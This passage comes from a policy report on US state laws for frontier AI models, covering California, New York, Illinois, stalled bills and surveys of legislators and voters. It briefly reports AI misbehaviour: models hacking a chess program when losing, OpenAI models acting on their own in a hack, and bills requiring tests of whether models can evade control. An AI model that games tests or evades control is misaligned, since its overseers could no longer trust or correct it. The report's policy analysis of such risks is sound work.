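These duties are the fourth degree of uptake, and the definitions compared earlier are the third. Some provisions have a lower degree in one text than in another. SB 53's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which makes due care a reason for the law, whereas SB 1047 made reasonable care a duty. The wording of a law cannot show the fifth degree, enforcement.

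The enacted laws come closest to a ban by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a company promises to hold back any model that passes a certain danger level and then releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

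New York's one firm prohibition, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts. Developers do not have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

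SB 1047 would have applied its shutdown requirement to companies that rented out large computing clusters, as well as to developers. These companies would have had to check who their biggest customers were and be able to cut off the computing those customers were using. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers.

SB 1047 would have required auditors to check compliance with a set of duties that included reasonable care and the ban on unsafe release. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, but they will cover only the narrower duties to follow a framework and publish information. In California and New York, a developer only has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, which Latham & Watkins call a "self-described policy commitment".

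The Illinois audits have other limits. The company can restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. The state has an express right to a redacted report but not to the full one, which SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general. The requirements for a safety framework and for audits both begin on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have little history to examine. The act does protect the audits fairly well, because a developer may follow a federal standard in place of the state's rules only if that standard includes equivalent audits.

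The incident deadlines are less strict than they look, because they apply only to certain events. SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act allow 72 hours, but for different events. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered near misses, such as a model acting on its own or a failure of safety controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act uses California's list, and most of the events on it involve a death or injury. Senator Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack is plausible on this wording because OpenAI's models acted on their own, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack raised the risk of critical harm.

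Penalties fell sharply after SB 1047. Under that bill, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. California can now seek at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The final version of New York's RAISE Act provides only for penalties, not the court orders that Gluck's comparison also lists, so the state's attorney general cannot use it to ask a judge to stop a release.

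### Disclosure as a first remedy

The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from a group whose affiliate had co-sponsored SB 1047, calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel". The texts support that description. Legislators kept severe risk as the reason for the law and added loss of control to the definition, but they removed the ban, the shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to recover damages. This suggests that supporters won agreement about the danger but not about how to address it. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that resembled existing company practice became law.

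But the same newsletter argues that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks. Newsom's expert group made a similar case for starting with transparency. Parts of the laws also seem to anticipate stricter rules later. SB 53's findings say that further legislation may be needed if smaller companies' models become dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and it must include any recommended changes to the law in its annual reports.

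Thin evidence is a good reason to hesitate over a ban that depends on whether a risk of catastrophe is "unreasonable", because there is no settled way to measure how likely a model is to cause one. SB 1047 at least listed factors for courts to consider, such as how a developer's safety protocol compared with its competitors'. The first version of the RAISE Act gave no such guidance, so Governor Hochul's complaint that it lacked specificity had some merit.

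Uncertainty about catastrophic risk is a much weaker reason for dropping the other remedies, shutdown capability and audits. A company can build a way to shut a model down without knowing how likely it is to need one. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if nobody is sure what the results mean. Both requirements faced other objections, such as cost, but those do not depend on how much is known about catastrophic risk.

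The disclosure argument also does not easily explain the narrower incident reports. If legislators mainly wanted evidence, reports of near misses would be among the most useful to collect, because they can show a growing danger before anyone dies. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have collected more of this evidence than the laws that replaced them. The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in 2025 that if AI's abilities advanced suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence might "even make mitigation impossible". A law that requires most incident reports only after someone has been hurt does little to address that problem.

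The wording therefore fits the first reading better. Starting with disclosure is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but that reasoning would justify broader reporting and probably audits. SB 315 comes closer to this than SB 53 does, though it uses the same narrow list of incidents.

Senator Gounardes seems to regard disclosure as only a first step. In May 2026 he introduced a bill that would have New York's new office set minimum standards for safety frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill-tracking site LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists no progress beyond the Senate's technology committee. If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, when the two-year session closes, he will have to reintroduce it.

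## States where frontier-model bills stalled or never appeared

California, New York and Illinois are the only states with a full frontier-model law. They share several traits, including large populations and Democratic governors, but these are not necessarily the reasons they acted. Legislators in several other states proposed similar laws without success, and most states never seriously considered one.

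### The bills that did not pass

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed 13 pending bills or pairs of matching bills from ten states in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) that had provisions specific to frontier or other general-purpose models as of March 3, 2026. California already had its law, and the other 39 states had no such bill on the list.

None of the 13 bills had become a full frontier law by October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covered only California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut's SB 5 passed, but its frontier provisions mainly protect whistleblowers. The list omitted Illinois's SB 315 because it was still a placeholder with no substantive text in March.

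| Bill | Main sponsor | Furthest stage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Rep. Sarah Lightner, Republican | Approval by one House committee | Business opposition and gridlock |
| Massachusetts S.2630, later part of an economic development bill | Sen. Barry Finegold, Democrat | Passage by the Senate | No matching text in the House bill |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Rep. Daniel Didech, Democrat | House Rules Committee | SB 315 took its place |
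| Illinois SB 3312 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat | No vote by the full Senate | SB 315 took its place |

Illinois has had failures as well as successes, since at least five other frontier bills have not passed there. Didech filed HB 4705 in January 2026, and it went back to the Rules Committee on March 27 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026). Two months later he was steering SB 315 through the House, so his first bill was more like an early draft than a defeat.

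HB 4705 combined frontier safety with child protection, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found the same combination in bills from Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Conservatives dominate all three legislatures, so the sponsors may have hoped that concern about child safety would win votes that concern about engineered pandemics would not. But an Illinois Democrat also used the combination, which may simply come from a shared template. Utah's HB 286, like Michigan's HB 4668, had a Republican sponsor.

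The tracker also lists frontier bills in Virginia and Vermont. Virginia's came up in a session when legislators dropped most AI bills or postponed them to 2027. Vermont's H.341 covered both foundation models and automated decisions, which other states usually handle in separate bills.

### Michigan HB 4668

Lightner introduced her bill on June 24, 2025, twelve days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and it resembled that act more than it did California's SB 53. According to the House Fiscal Agency's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the bill required developers to publish and follow a safety protocol that explained how they tested whether a model could evade control. The bill covered companies that had spent at least $5 million on computing for one model and at least $100 million on all their models in the past year.

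In some ways Lightner's bill was stricter than any of the three enacted laws. It required annual audits from January 2026 and a new risk report every 90 days. It also counted cyberattacks that a model only assisted, which the enacted laws leave out. But it let developers decide which incidents to report, and it capped the fine for punishing a whistleblower at $500, apart from any damages the employee won in court.

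Accounts of the bill's minimum scale of harm agree on more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, but differ on the alternative threshold of monetary damage. The House Fiscal Agency puts it at $1 million, while CSIS and *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from the Michigan political news service MIRS, put it at $1 billion. Lightner probably intended the larger figure, since at $1 million a single ransomware attack on a hospital could have counted as a catastrophe.

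Two AI safety advocates testified before the House Judiciary Committee: Andrew Doris of Secure AI, which later helped shape the Illinois law, and Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Kroth described a test in which models hacked a chess program when they were losing, and said the same behavior would be much less funny in health care or industrial control systems. California's committee staff had also cited the test that spring.

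Most of the questions MIRS reported were practical. Members asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system committed a crime, who would police the developers, and whether the bill would conflict with federal policy. Representative Kelly Breen, a Democrat, brought up Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but she was asking whether the law could adapt to new technology.

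Lightner had paired the bill with HB 4667, which would have created felonies for using AI to commit crimes. She called AI "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty". Lightner presented AI partly as a law-and-order issue, whereas sponsors in New York and California had talked about product safety and corporate promises. The pairing had a drawback, because some of the criticism at the hearing was about the felonies. Breen worried that an eight-year sentence for using AI in "any crime" could apply to someone who prank-called a bar.

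The Judiciary Committee approved HB 4668 without changes on September 10, 2025. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) shows that the bill then went to the Communications and Technology Committee and, a week later, to the Regulatory Reform Committee. By March 19, 2026, it was back with Communications and Technology, according to LegiList's *HB 4668*, which lists no later action. If the legislature does not pass the bill by the end of 2026, Lightner will have to reintroduce it.

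Lightner's usual allies were among the opponents. The Michigan Chamber, the state's main business lobby, called the bill well-intentioned but impractical in *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), and said it would discourage open-source development. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, predicted that Lightner's bills would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia. This objection to HB 4668 was weak because none of the best-known frontier developers is headquartered in Michigan.

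Divided government may have mattered as much as the opposition. Republicans controlled the Michigan House and Democrats the Senate, and Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) warned of the problem two months before the committee vote. Gridlock alone does not explain why the bill never reached a vote in the House, which Lightner's party controlled. House leaders may have doubted the bill or seen no point in passing something the Senate would ignore.

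### Massachusetts

Massachusetts Senator Barry Finegold filed S.37, his first frontier bill of the session, in January 2025. The Legislature's summary of the bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, begins with a trust fund to support the state's AI hub. In *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), Senator Mike Moore, who reported the bill for its committee, described its main purpose as creating a permanent state board. Like CalCompute in California, these provisions let legislators support the bill without thinking much about catastrophe.

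The committee's redraft, S.2630, reproduced California's text and left outside evaluation optional. It went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee in October 2025. Finegold then found another route through a large economic development bill. He co-chaired the joint committee handling it, and by July 1, 2026, a version before that committee contained a section on frontier models.

The House did not follow. Representative Mark Cusack, a Democrat, proposed adding a full frontier chapter to its version. His proposal, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, went well beyond SB 53. It would have covered developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research. The spending threshold would have covered startups that spend heavily but earn little.

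Cusack's amendment also required an independent evaluation at least every 180 days. Evaluators would have had access to a company's most capable models, judged each catastrophic risk for themselves, and said whether they disagreed with the company's assessment. Secure AI's Scott Wisor had wanted something close to this in Illinois.

Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), had already opposed the frontier section in the joint committee. In a second letter, they wrote that the amendment's audit requirements raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". The House passed its bill on July 8 by 148 to 2 with no frontier provisions.

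The Senate, by contrast, approved AI rules just after midnight on July 24, as part of a $575.4 million borrowing package that also contained a disputed change to a tax rebate law (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

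The Massachusetts proposal became stricter between October 2025 and July 2026, whereas legislators in California and New York weakened their frontier bills over time. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in the meantime, and Illinois had shown that an audit requirement could pass, so Massachusetts senators may have thought they could require more.

AI companies disagreed over the stricter Massachusetts proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's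 *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The reviews would certainly take time from staff who prepare releases. But Cusack's similar text tied evaluations to a calendar and the company's risk reports, not to each new model, so any delay would probably be indirect.

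The Massachusetts bill is still pending. Six legislators, including Finegold, have been negotiating a joint version since July 30, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). They have until January 5, 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills die. In early December, the House's chief negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills that were then in such negotiations.

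Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, did not include the AI rules in her original economic development proposal, and she has been trying to attract AI companies. If the rules are dropped, the reason could be her priorities, the House's doubts, or a disagreement about tax rebates. Putting a proposal in a large package gets it to a vote sooner but also exposes it to disputes over the rest of the package.

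### Colorado and Texas

Colorado has done as much as any state to regulate AI without addressing catastrophic risk. Its 2024 act, SB 205, required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or a place in school. The act would not have covered a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, because that use involves no decision about a person's access to such things.

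Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act despite his doubts, and it never took effect. A federal lawsuit challenged it, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the act. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, the new law relies on notice and disclosure. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs, and takes effect in January 2027.

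Colorado and California both ended up with disclosure laws after industry fought stricter rules. This suggests that companies resist binding duties whatever harm those duties are meant to prevent.

Texas passed its main AI law, HB 149, in June 2025. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) describes the law as applying mostly to government. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and they may not use it for social scoring, which rates people on their behavior or character. The law also lets companies test AI products under relaxed rules for up to 36 months and creates a state AI council.

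HB 149's closest approach to regulating catastrophic misuse is its ban on developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging crime or physical harm. The ban depends on intent, so it would not apply to a company that carelessly released a model capable of helping terrorists. Frontier laws mainly address that kind of carelessness.

An earlier Texas draft, HB 1709, resembled Colorado's act. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, dropped most of its duties on private companies when he replaced it with HB 149. Those duties concerned discrimination in high-risk decisions, so dropping them is not evidence that legislators considered frontier risks and rejected them. It is unclear whether any witness raised such risks in either state. The best evidence for Colorado is the list of speakers to its AI task force, which included no organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

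Timing also limits what one can infer from Texas. Its legislature, like those of Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, held no regular session in 2026. California enacted the first frontier-model law in September 2025, so legislators in these four states cannot copy it in a regular session until 2027.

Montana has no frontier-model law, but its 2025 "Right to Compute" law covers some uses of AI where a failure could be very serious. The law protects people's access to computing, and the Cato Institute notes that it also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy. This duty falls on the operator of the power plant or water system, not on the company that trained the model.

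### What passing and failing states have in common

The table compares the three states that enacted frontier-model laws with four others. Its descriptions of the legislatures follow the National Conference of State Legislatures, which groups them by members' workload, pay and staff.

| State | Frontier law | Party control in 2025 | Legislature | Earlier text to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Enacted | Democratic | Full-time | SB 1047 |
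| New York | Enacted | Democratic | Full-time | SB 1047, then SB 53 |
| Illinois | Enacted | Democratic | Nearly full-time | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Massachusetts | In negotiation | Democratic | Nearly full-time | SB 53 |
| Michigan | Stalled | Divided | Full-time | RAISE Act as first passed |
| Colorado | None on the IAPP's list | Democratic | Between full-time and part-time | SB 1047, then SB 53 |
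| Texas | None on the IAPP's list | Republican | Between full-time and part-time | SB 1047 |

Party control has the clearest association with passage. In 2025, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in 15 states, including all three that enacted these laws. The chance that three states picked at random would all be in that group is about 1 in 43, but the three enactments were not independent, because New York and Illinois copied California. Democratic control was also not enough in Colorado or Washington. Republicans sponsored the bills in Michigan and Utah, and many Republicans in Illinois voted for SB 315.

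A full-time legislature with plenty of staff may help a state handle a technical subject, as with California's committee analyses. Michigan's legislature is also full-time and well staffed, but the bill there still stalled.

A local AI industry could help or hurt a frontier-model bill. California legislators can question frontier developers who work nearby, but their governor has more to lose if those companies leave. New York and Illinois passed laws though neither is home to a leading developer, while Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, did not.

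Active advocates and an existing bill to copy seem to better explain where frontier-model bills are introduced than where they pass. Secure AI worked on the bills in Michigan and Illinois, and Anthropic supported those in Illinois and Massachusetts. After California enacted SB 53, legislators in any state could copy it.

Perhaps the most useful comparison is between Illinois and Massachusetts, which are alike on nearly all of these points. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the final bill, leaders of both parties put their names to it, and the governor promised to sign. In Massachusetts, the companies disagree, the House left the rules out, and the governor has other priorities. These differences reflect one year's politics more than lasting features of either state, and Massachusetts could still pass its bill in January.

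Three enactments are too few to show which factor mattered. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so many explanations fit three cases equally well. Parinandi and colleagues linked AI task forces to consumer-protection laws. They could look for statistical patterns because states had passed many AI laws of different kinds. Their study predates the first frontier law, and its results may not apply to frontier-model legislation, which so few legislatures have taken up.

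### Reasons to leave the subject alone

A state may have had good reasons not to regulate frontier models. The Free State Foundation, a think tank that favors light regulation, complains that state lawmakers have had little chance to understand the technology or study the costs of regulating it. The concern is fair for a legislature that meets for a few months with a small staff. It applies less to disclosure laws, which mostly require companies to explain what they already do. Independent evaluations require more expertise, though the evaluators would supply much of it.

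The argument that national security is a federal matter is stronger. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons, and by mid-2026 five leading AI companies had agreed to let a federal center test their models before release, according to CSIS. Even supporters of state laws accept part of the argument. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported Finegold's view that regulating AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in. Doris told Michigan's legislators that he would support the same bill in Congress, but that Congress was moving too slowly.

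In September 2026, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, appealed to Congress for a federal law (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Attorney General Nessel Calls on Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI*, 2026). By then, Michigan's bill had been stalled for a year. Her appeal does not imply that she thought states should do nothing in the meantime.

Legislators in smaller states also have less reason to pass a frontier-model bill because the same few companies must comply with California's law wherever their users live, and anyone in Colorado or Texas can read what those companies publish. A fourth or fifth copy of SB 53 would add little safety, and a legislature with limited time might reasonably spend it on chatbots or hiring software. Opponents seldom make this argument, and it does not apply to Massachusetts, where the Senate's version would produce evaluations that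 no other state requires.

There is little evidence that these reasons decided the matter in most states. Business groups and think tanks gave them when opposing particular bills. In the 39 states with no frontier bill on the IAPP's list, legislators had no vote to explain. Some may have thought the subject belonged to Congress, and others may never have heard the catastrophic-risk argument from anyone they trusted.

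## Experiments and surveys with state legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists emailed about 7,300 state legislators to find out what would interest them in AI. They tested stories and facts, and economic and ethical themes, but do not describe testing a theme of catastrophe. A survey of legislators that winter included no questions about extinction, engineered pandemics or loss of control. Most of the experimental evidence on the catastrophic-risk argument therefore comes from studies of the public. It suggests that voters would penalize companies for AI disasters, but that messages about jobs and children move them more than messages about extinction.

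### The email experiment

Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, ran the experiment with a nonpartisan AI think tank. They wrote six versions of an email inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that December and assigned the versions at random.

Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral, factual information with a fact sheet. A control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

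*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reported that stories raised legislators' engagement by about 30 percent compared with the control version, and that expert information did about as well. This surprised the researchers, because governments put so much effort into acquiring technical expertise on AI. Legislators of both parties responded to social and ethical issues about as much as to economic and geopolitical ones.

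Where the legislators worked mattered more. Those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed an AI law. The first result fits with California, New York and Illinois all having full-time or nearly full-time legislatures, though answering emails is a small part of what a well-staffed office can do.

The experiment provides little evidence about how legislators would have responded to a message about catastrophic risk. A wrongful arrest has a named victim, and legislators already knew about competition with China. An engineered pandemic is less familiar and, because it has not happened, has no victims to describe. A message about one could have done much worse or much better than the two familiar themes, even if those two did equally well.

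A click is also weak evidence of support. A legislator might open a fact sheet on facial recognition because they want to restrict the technology, buy it for the state police, or prepare for an argument with a colleague. An aide may have clicked instead. The experiment measured attention, which a bill needs early on, but legislators followed SB 1047 closely and many of them still opposed it.

The 30 percent is also a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10 percent of offices to 13 percent, or from 1 percent to 1.3 percent.

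### The legislator survey

The same two researchers and a third political scientist followed the experiment with an online survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026). They invited 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate just under 2 percent. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. Respondents were also probably more interested in AI than those who didn't answer.

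Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Forty-five percent would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Only privacy laws had more support among the kinds of legislation listed.

Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties on several of these questions and described this as bipartisan agreement. The sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans is too small to support that conclusion well. A gap between the parties would usually have to reach about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed real disagreements smaller than that.

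The large partisan gaps are more reliable. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted government to monitor AI and offer incentives. Fifty-one percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

The question closest to catastrophic risk was about autonomous weapons. It mentioned the possibility of a "reckless arms race", but also better national security and fewer soldiers in danger. Among the legislators, 65 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent offers no such benefits, so these answers are a poor guide to what legislators would have thought of that risk.

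The survey also asked whom policymakers should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but on ethical and social issues, both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second on average. If legislators still held that view in 2025, Governor Newsom may have helped SB 53 with both parties by choosing academics and the head of a think tank to lead his expert group.

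### What divides the parties

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They used both to develop a theory of why only some AI bills divide the parties. They identified four "partisan triggers", each of which can unite or divide legislators.

| Trigger | Tends to unite the parties | Tends to divide them |
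|---|---|---|
| How sponsors define the problem | Secrecy, privacy, or a problem that seems new | Racial bias and other subjects the parties already fight over |
| What the law requires | Notice, consent and disclosure | Binding rules and larger government agencies |
| Who takes part | Academics, and industries that AI threatens | Business groups on one side and civil rights groups on the other |
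| Which policy area the bill falls into | Government's own use of technology, or a mixture of areas | Areas with long-standing party positions, such as criminal justice |

Idaho's law concerned software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its Republican sponsor at first wanted to require proof that such software was free of bias. An opponent dismissed algorithmic bias as "a theoretical potential problem", and the bill narrowly got out of committee. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept one that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The legislature passed that version unanimously. The bill also had help from the bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release more defendants without bail.

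A 2019 Illinois law with bipartisan support required employers to tell applicants if AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, although the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

In 2021, Colorado legislators voted along party lines to pass a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Insurance associations opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, a law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. The law covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to treat as another dispute about crime.

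The researchers call this last tactic "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is a policy area, such as insurance or education, with its own interest groups, usual solutions and familiar arguments. AI affects many of these areas, so a sponsor can attach a bill to whichever is most favorable. Unlike choosing a favorable committee or court, this changes what the bill seems to be about.

Frontier-model laws fit much of the theory, although the case studies predate the first such law. Neither party had an established position on engineered pandemics or loss of control, and SB 53 relied mainly on disclosure. Sponsors also attached frontier provisions to politically easier subjects: child safety in several states, new felonies in Michigan and economic development in Massachusetts. However, part of this fit is hindsight, because every bill has to be placed somewhere and almost any placement could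 count as shopping.

The theory is also better at explaining how the parties vote than whether a bill passes. Colorado's insurance law passed without Republican votes because Democrats had the majority. Democrats also controlled the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws, so sponsors there did not strictly need Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted laws and acknowledge that they could not observe bills that partisan conflict had killed.

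The researchers warn that a lopsided vote can hide disagreement. In what they call a "pseudo-consensus", Republicans may accept a mild law to avoid a stricter one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step. The Illinois House's 110 to 0 vote for SB 315 could partly reflect such a pseudo-consensus. A vote on whether the state could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model would make it clearer how far Illinois legislators agree.

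### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The email experiment and the legislator survey took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, many legislators had probably never used a general-purpose AI model. The survey introduced AI with examples such as spam filters, factory robots and skin cancer diagnosis.

Support for government regulation of AI among local elected officials rose from 56 percent in spring 2022 to 74 percent in spring 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The study surveyed county, town and city officials, with a new sample of just over 500 respondents each year.

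The researchers cannot be certain that ChatGPT caused the change, but an 18-point shift in a year is a good reason not to rely on answers from 2021. It is less clear whether the parties were converging. The gap between them halved, from 32 points to 16, but the narrowing was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other differences among the officials. Jacobson and colleagues instead expected AI to become more partisan as lobbying became better organized and bills more demanding. Both could be true, since a Republican might agree that government should regulate AI and still vote against most bills that would do it.

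Hatz and colleagues asked local officials questions that were somewhat closer to catastrophic risk than those in the legislator survey. Fifty-six percent of the officials expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely by 2050. The share who thought AI's overall effect on the country through 2100 would be negative rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023.

The survey also included a small experiment on long-term thinking. Before answering the question about 2100, randomly chosen officials were asked to think about children born in their community today who might still be alive then. This had no statistically significant effect on the answers. The prompt did not mention any danger, so the result does not show that warnings about the long term fail to persuade officials.

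State politics has also changed since these surveys. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) listed preventing an AI-caused catastrophe among the main subjects of state AI legislation, along with children's chatbots and employers' use of AI. Legislators today have probably already heard about AI from constituents, companies and advocates, so the same email might have a smaller effect than it did in 2021.

### Extinction, weapons and everyday harms

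Researchers have tested messages about catastrophic AI risk on the public. Critics often say that such messages distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read none, and then rated various possible outcomes.

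Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants who read them in the second experiment rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower, but the larger third experiment did not find this effect. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

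This agrees with the count of state bills, which showed no sign that catastrophic risk had pushed discrimination off the agenda. But the experiments did not test how legislatures work. Survey participants can rate every risk as serious without having to divide a committee's limited hearings and staff among them.

A message can also change beliefs without making anyone act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

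Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for advocacy and communications organizations, and they want the public to demand stronger AI regulation. They write that early warnings about existential risk had moved them personally, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail. However, their method ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme had three messages, so one badly written message could lower the result for the whole theme, as happened with mental health.

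The difference between weapons and extinction matters for state legislation because Senator Wiener had already chosen to emphasize weapons in 2024. The results suggest his choice was sensible, but they came too late to have influenced it.

### Voter polls in 2026

Voters strongly favor AI regulation in recent polls, but organizations with a position on the subject commissioned many of these polls. The table gives some results from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute describes its research as independent, though it put its conclusion in the title. The first row quotes the poll question, and the other rows are paraphrases.

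| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| "more excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks" | 18% excited, 56% concerned |
| Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
| Is the risk of losing control of AI serious, and should Congress make sure it is addressed? | 84% agree, 7% disagree |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
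| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Federal national-security testing of the most capable models? | 59% support, 23% oppose |

Support for federal oversight depended heavily on the wording of the question, ranging from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions. The highest figure came from a choice between standards and no regulation, an alternative few people would pick. The description of the standards also mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control.

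The off-switch question didn't mention any downsides or specify a mechanism, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The loss-of-control question combined two claims, so someone who doubted the danger but wanted Congress to look into it couldn't answer accurately. True support is probably lower than 84 or 86 percent, but the error would have to be very large for most respondents to be opposed.

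*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. The survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Toscano and Stone asked whether AI companies should face "major financial fines or penalties" in five situations involving particular harms.

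Seventy percent said yes if an AI system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Sixty-nine percent said yes if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Fewer said yes if it made a major error in a legal case (58 percent) or gave a student incorrect study help (43 percent).

Voters were therefore about as willing to punish companies for a rogue system or a terrorist attack as for a child's death. This is consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that existential risk is a poor way to mobilize people, because someone can support a penalty when a pollster asks about it and never think of writing to a legislator. The two studies also described different dangers, and a power failure is much easier to imagine than human extinction.

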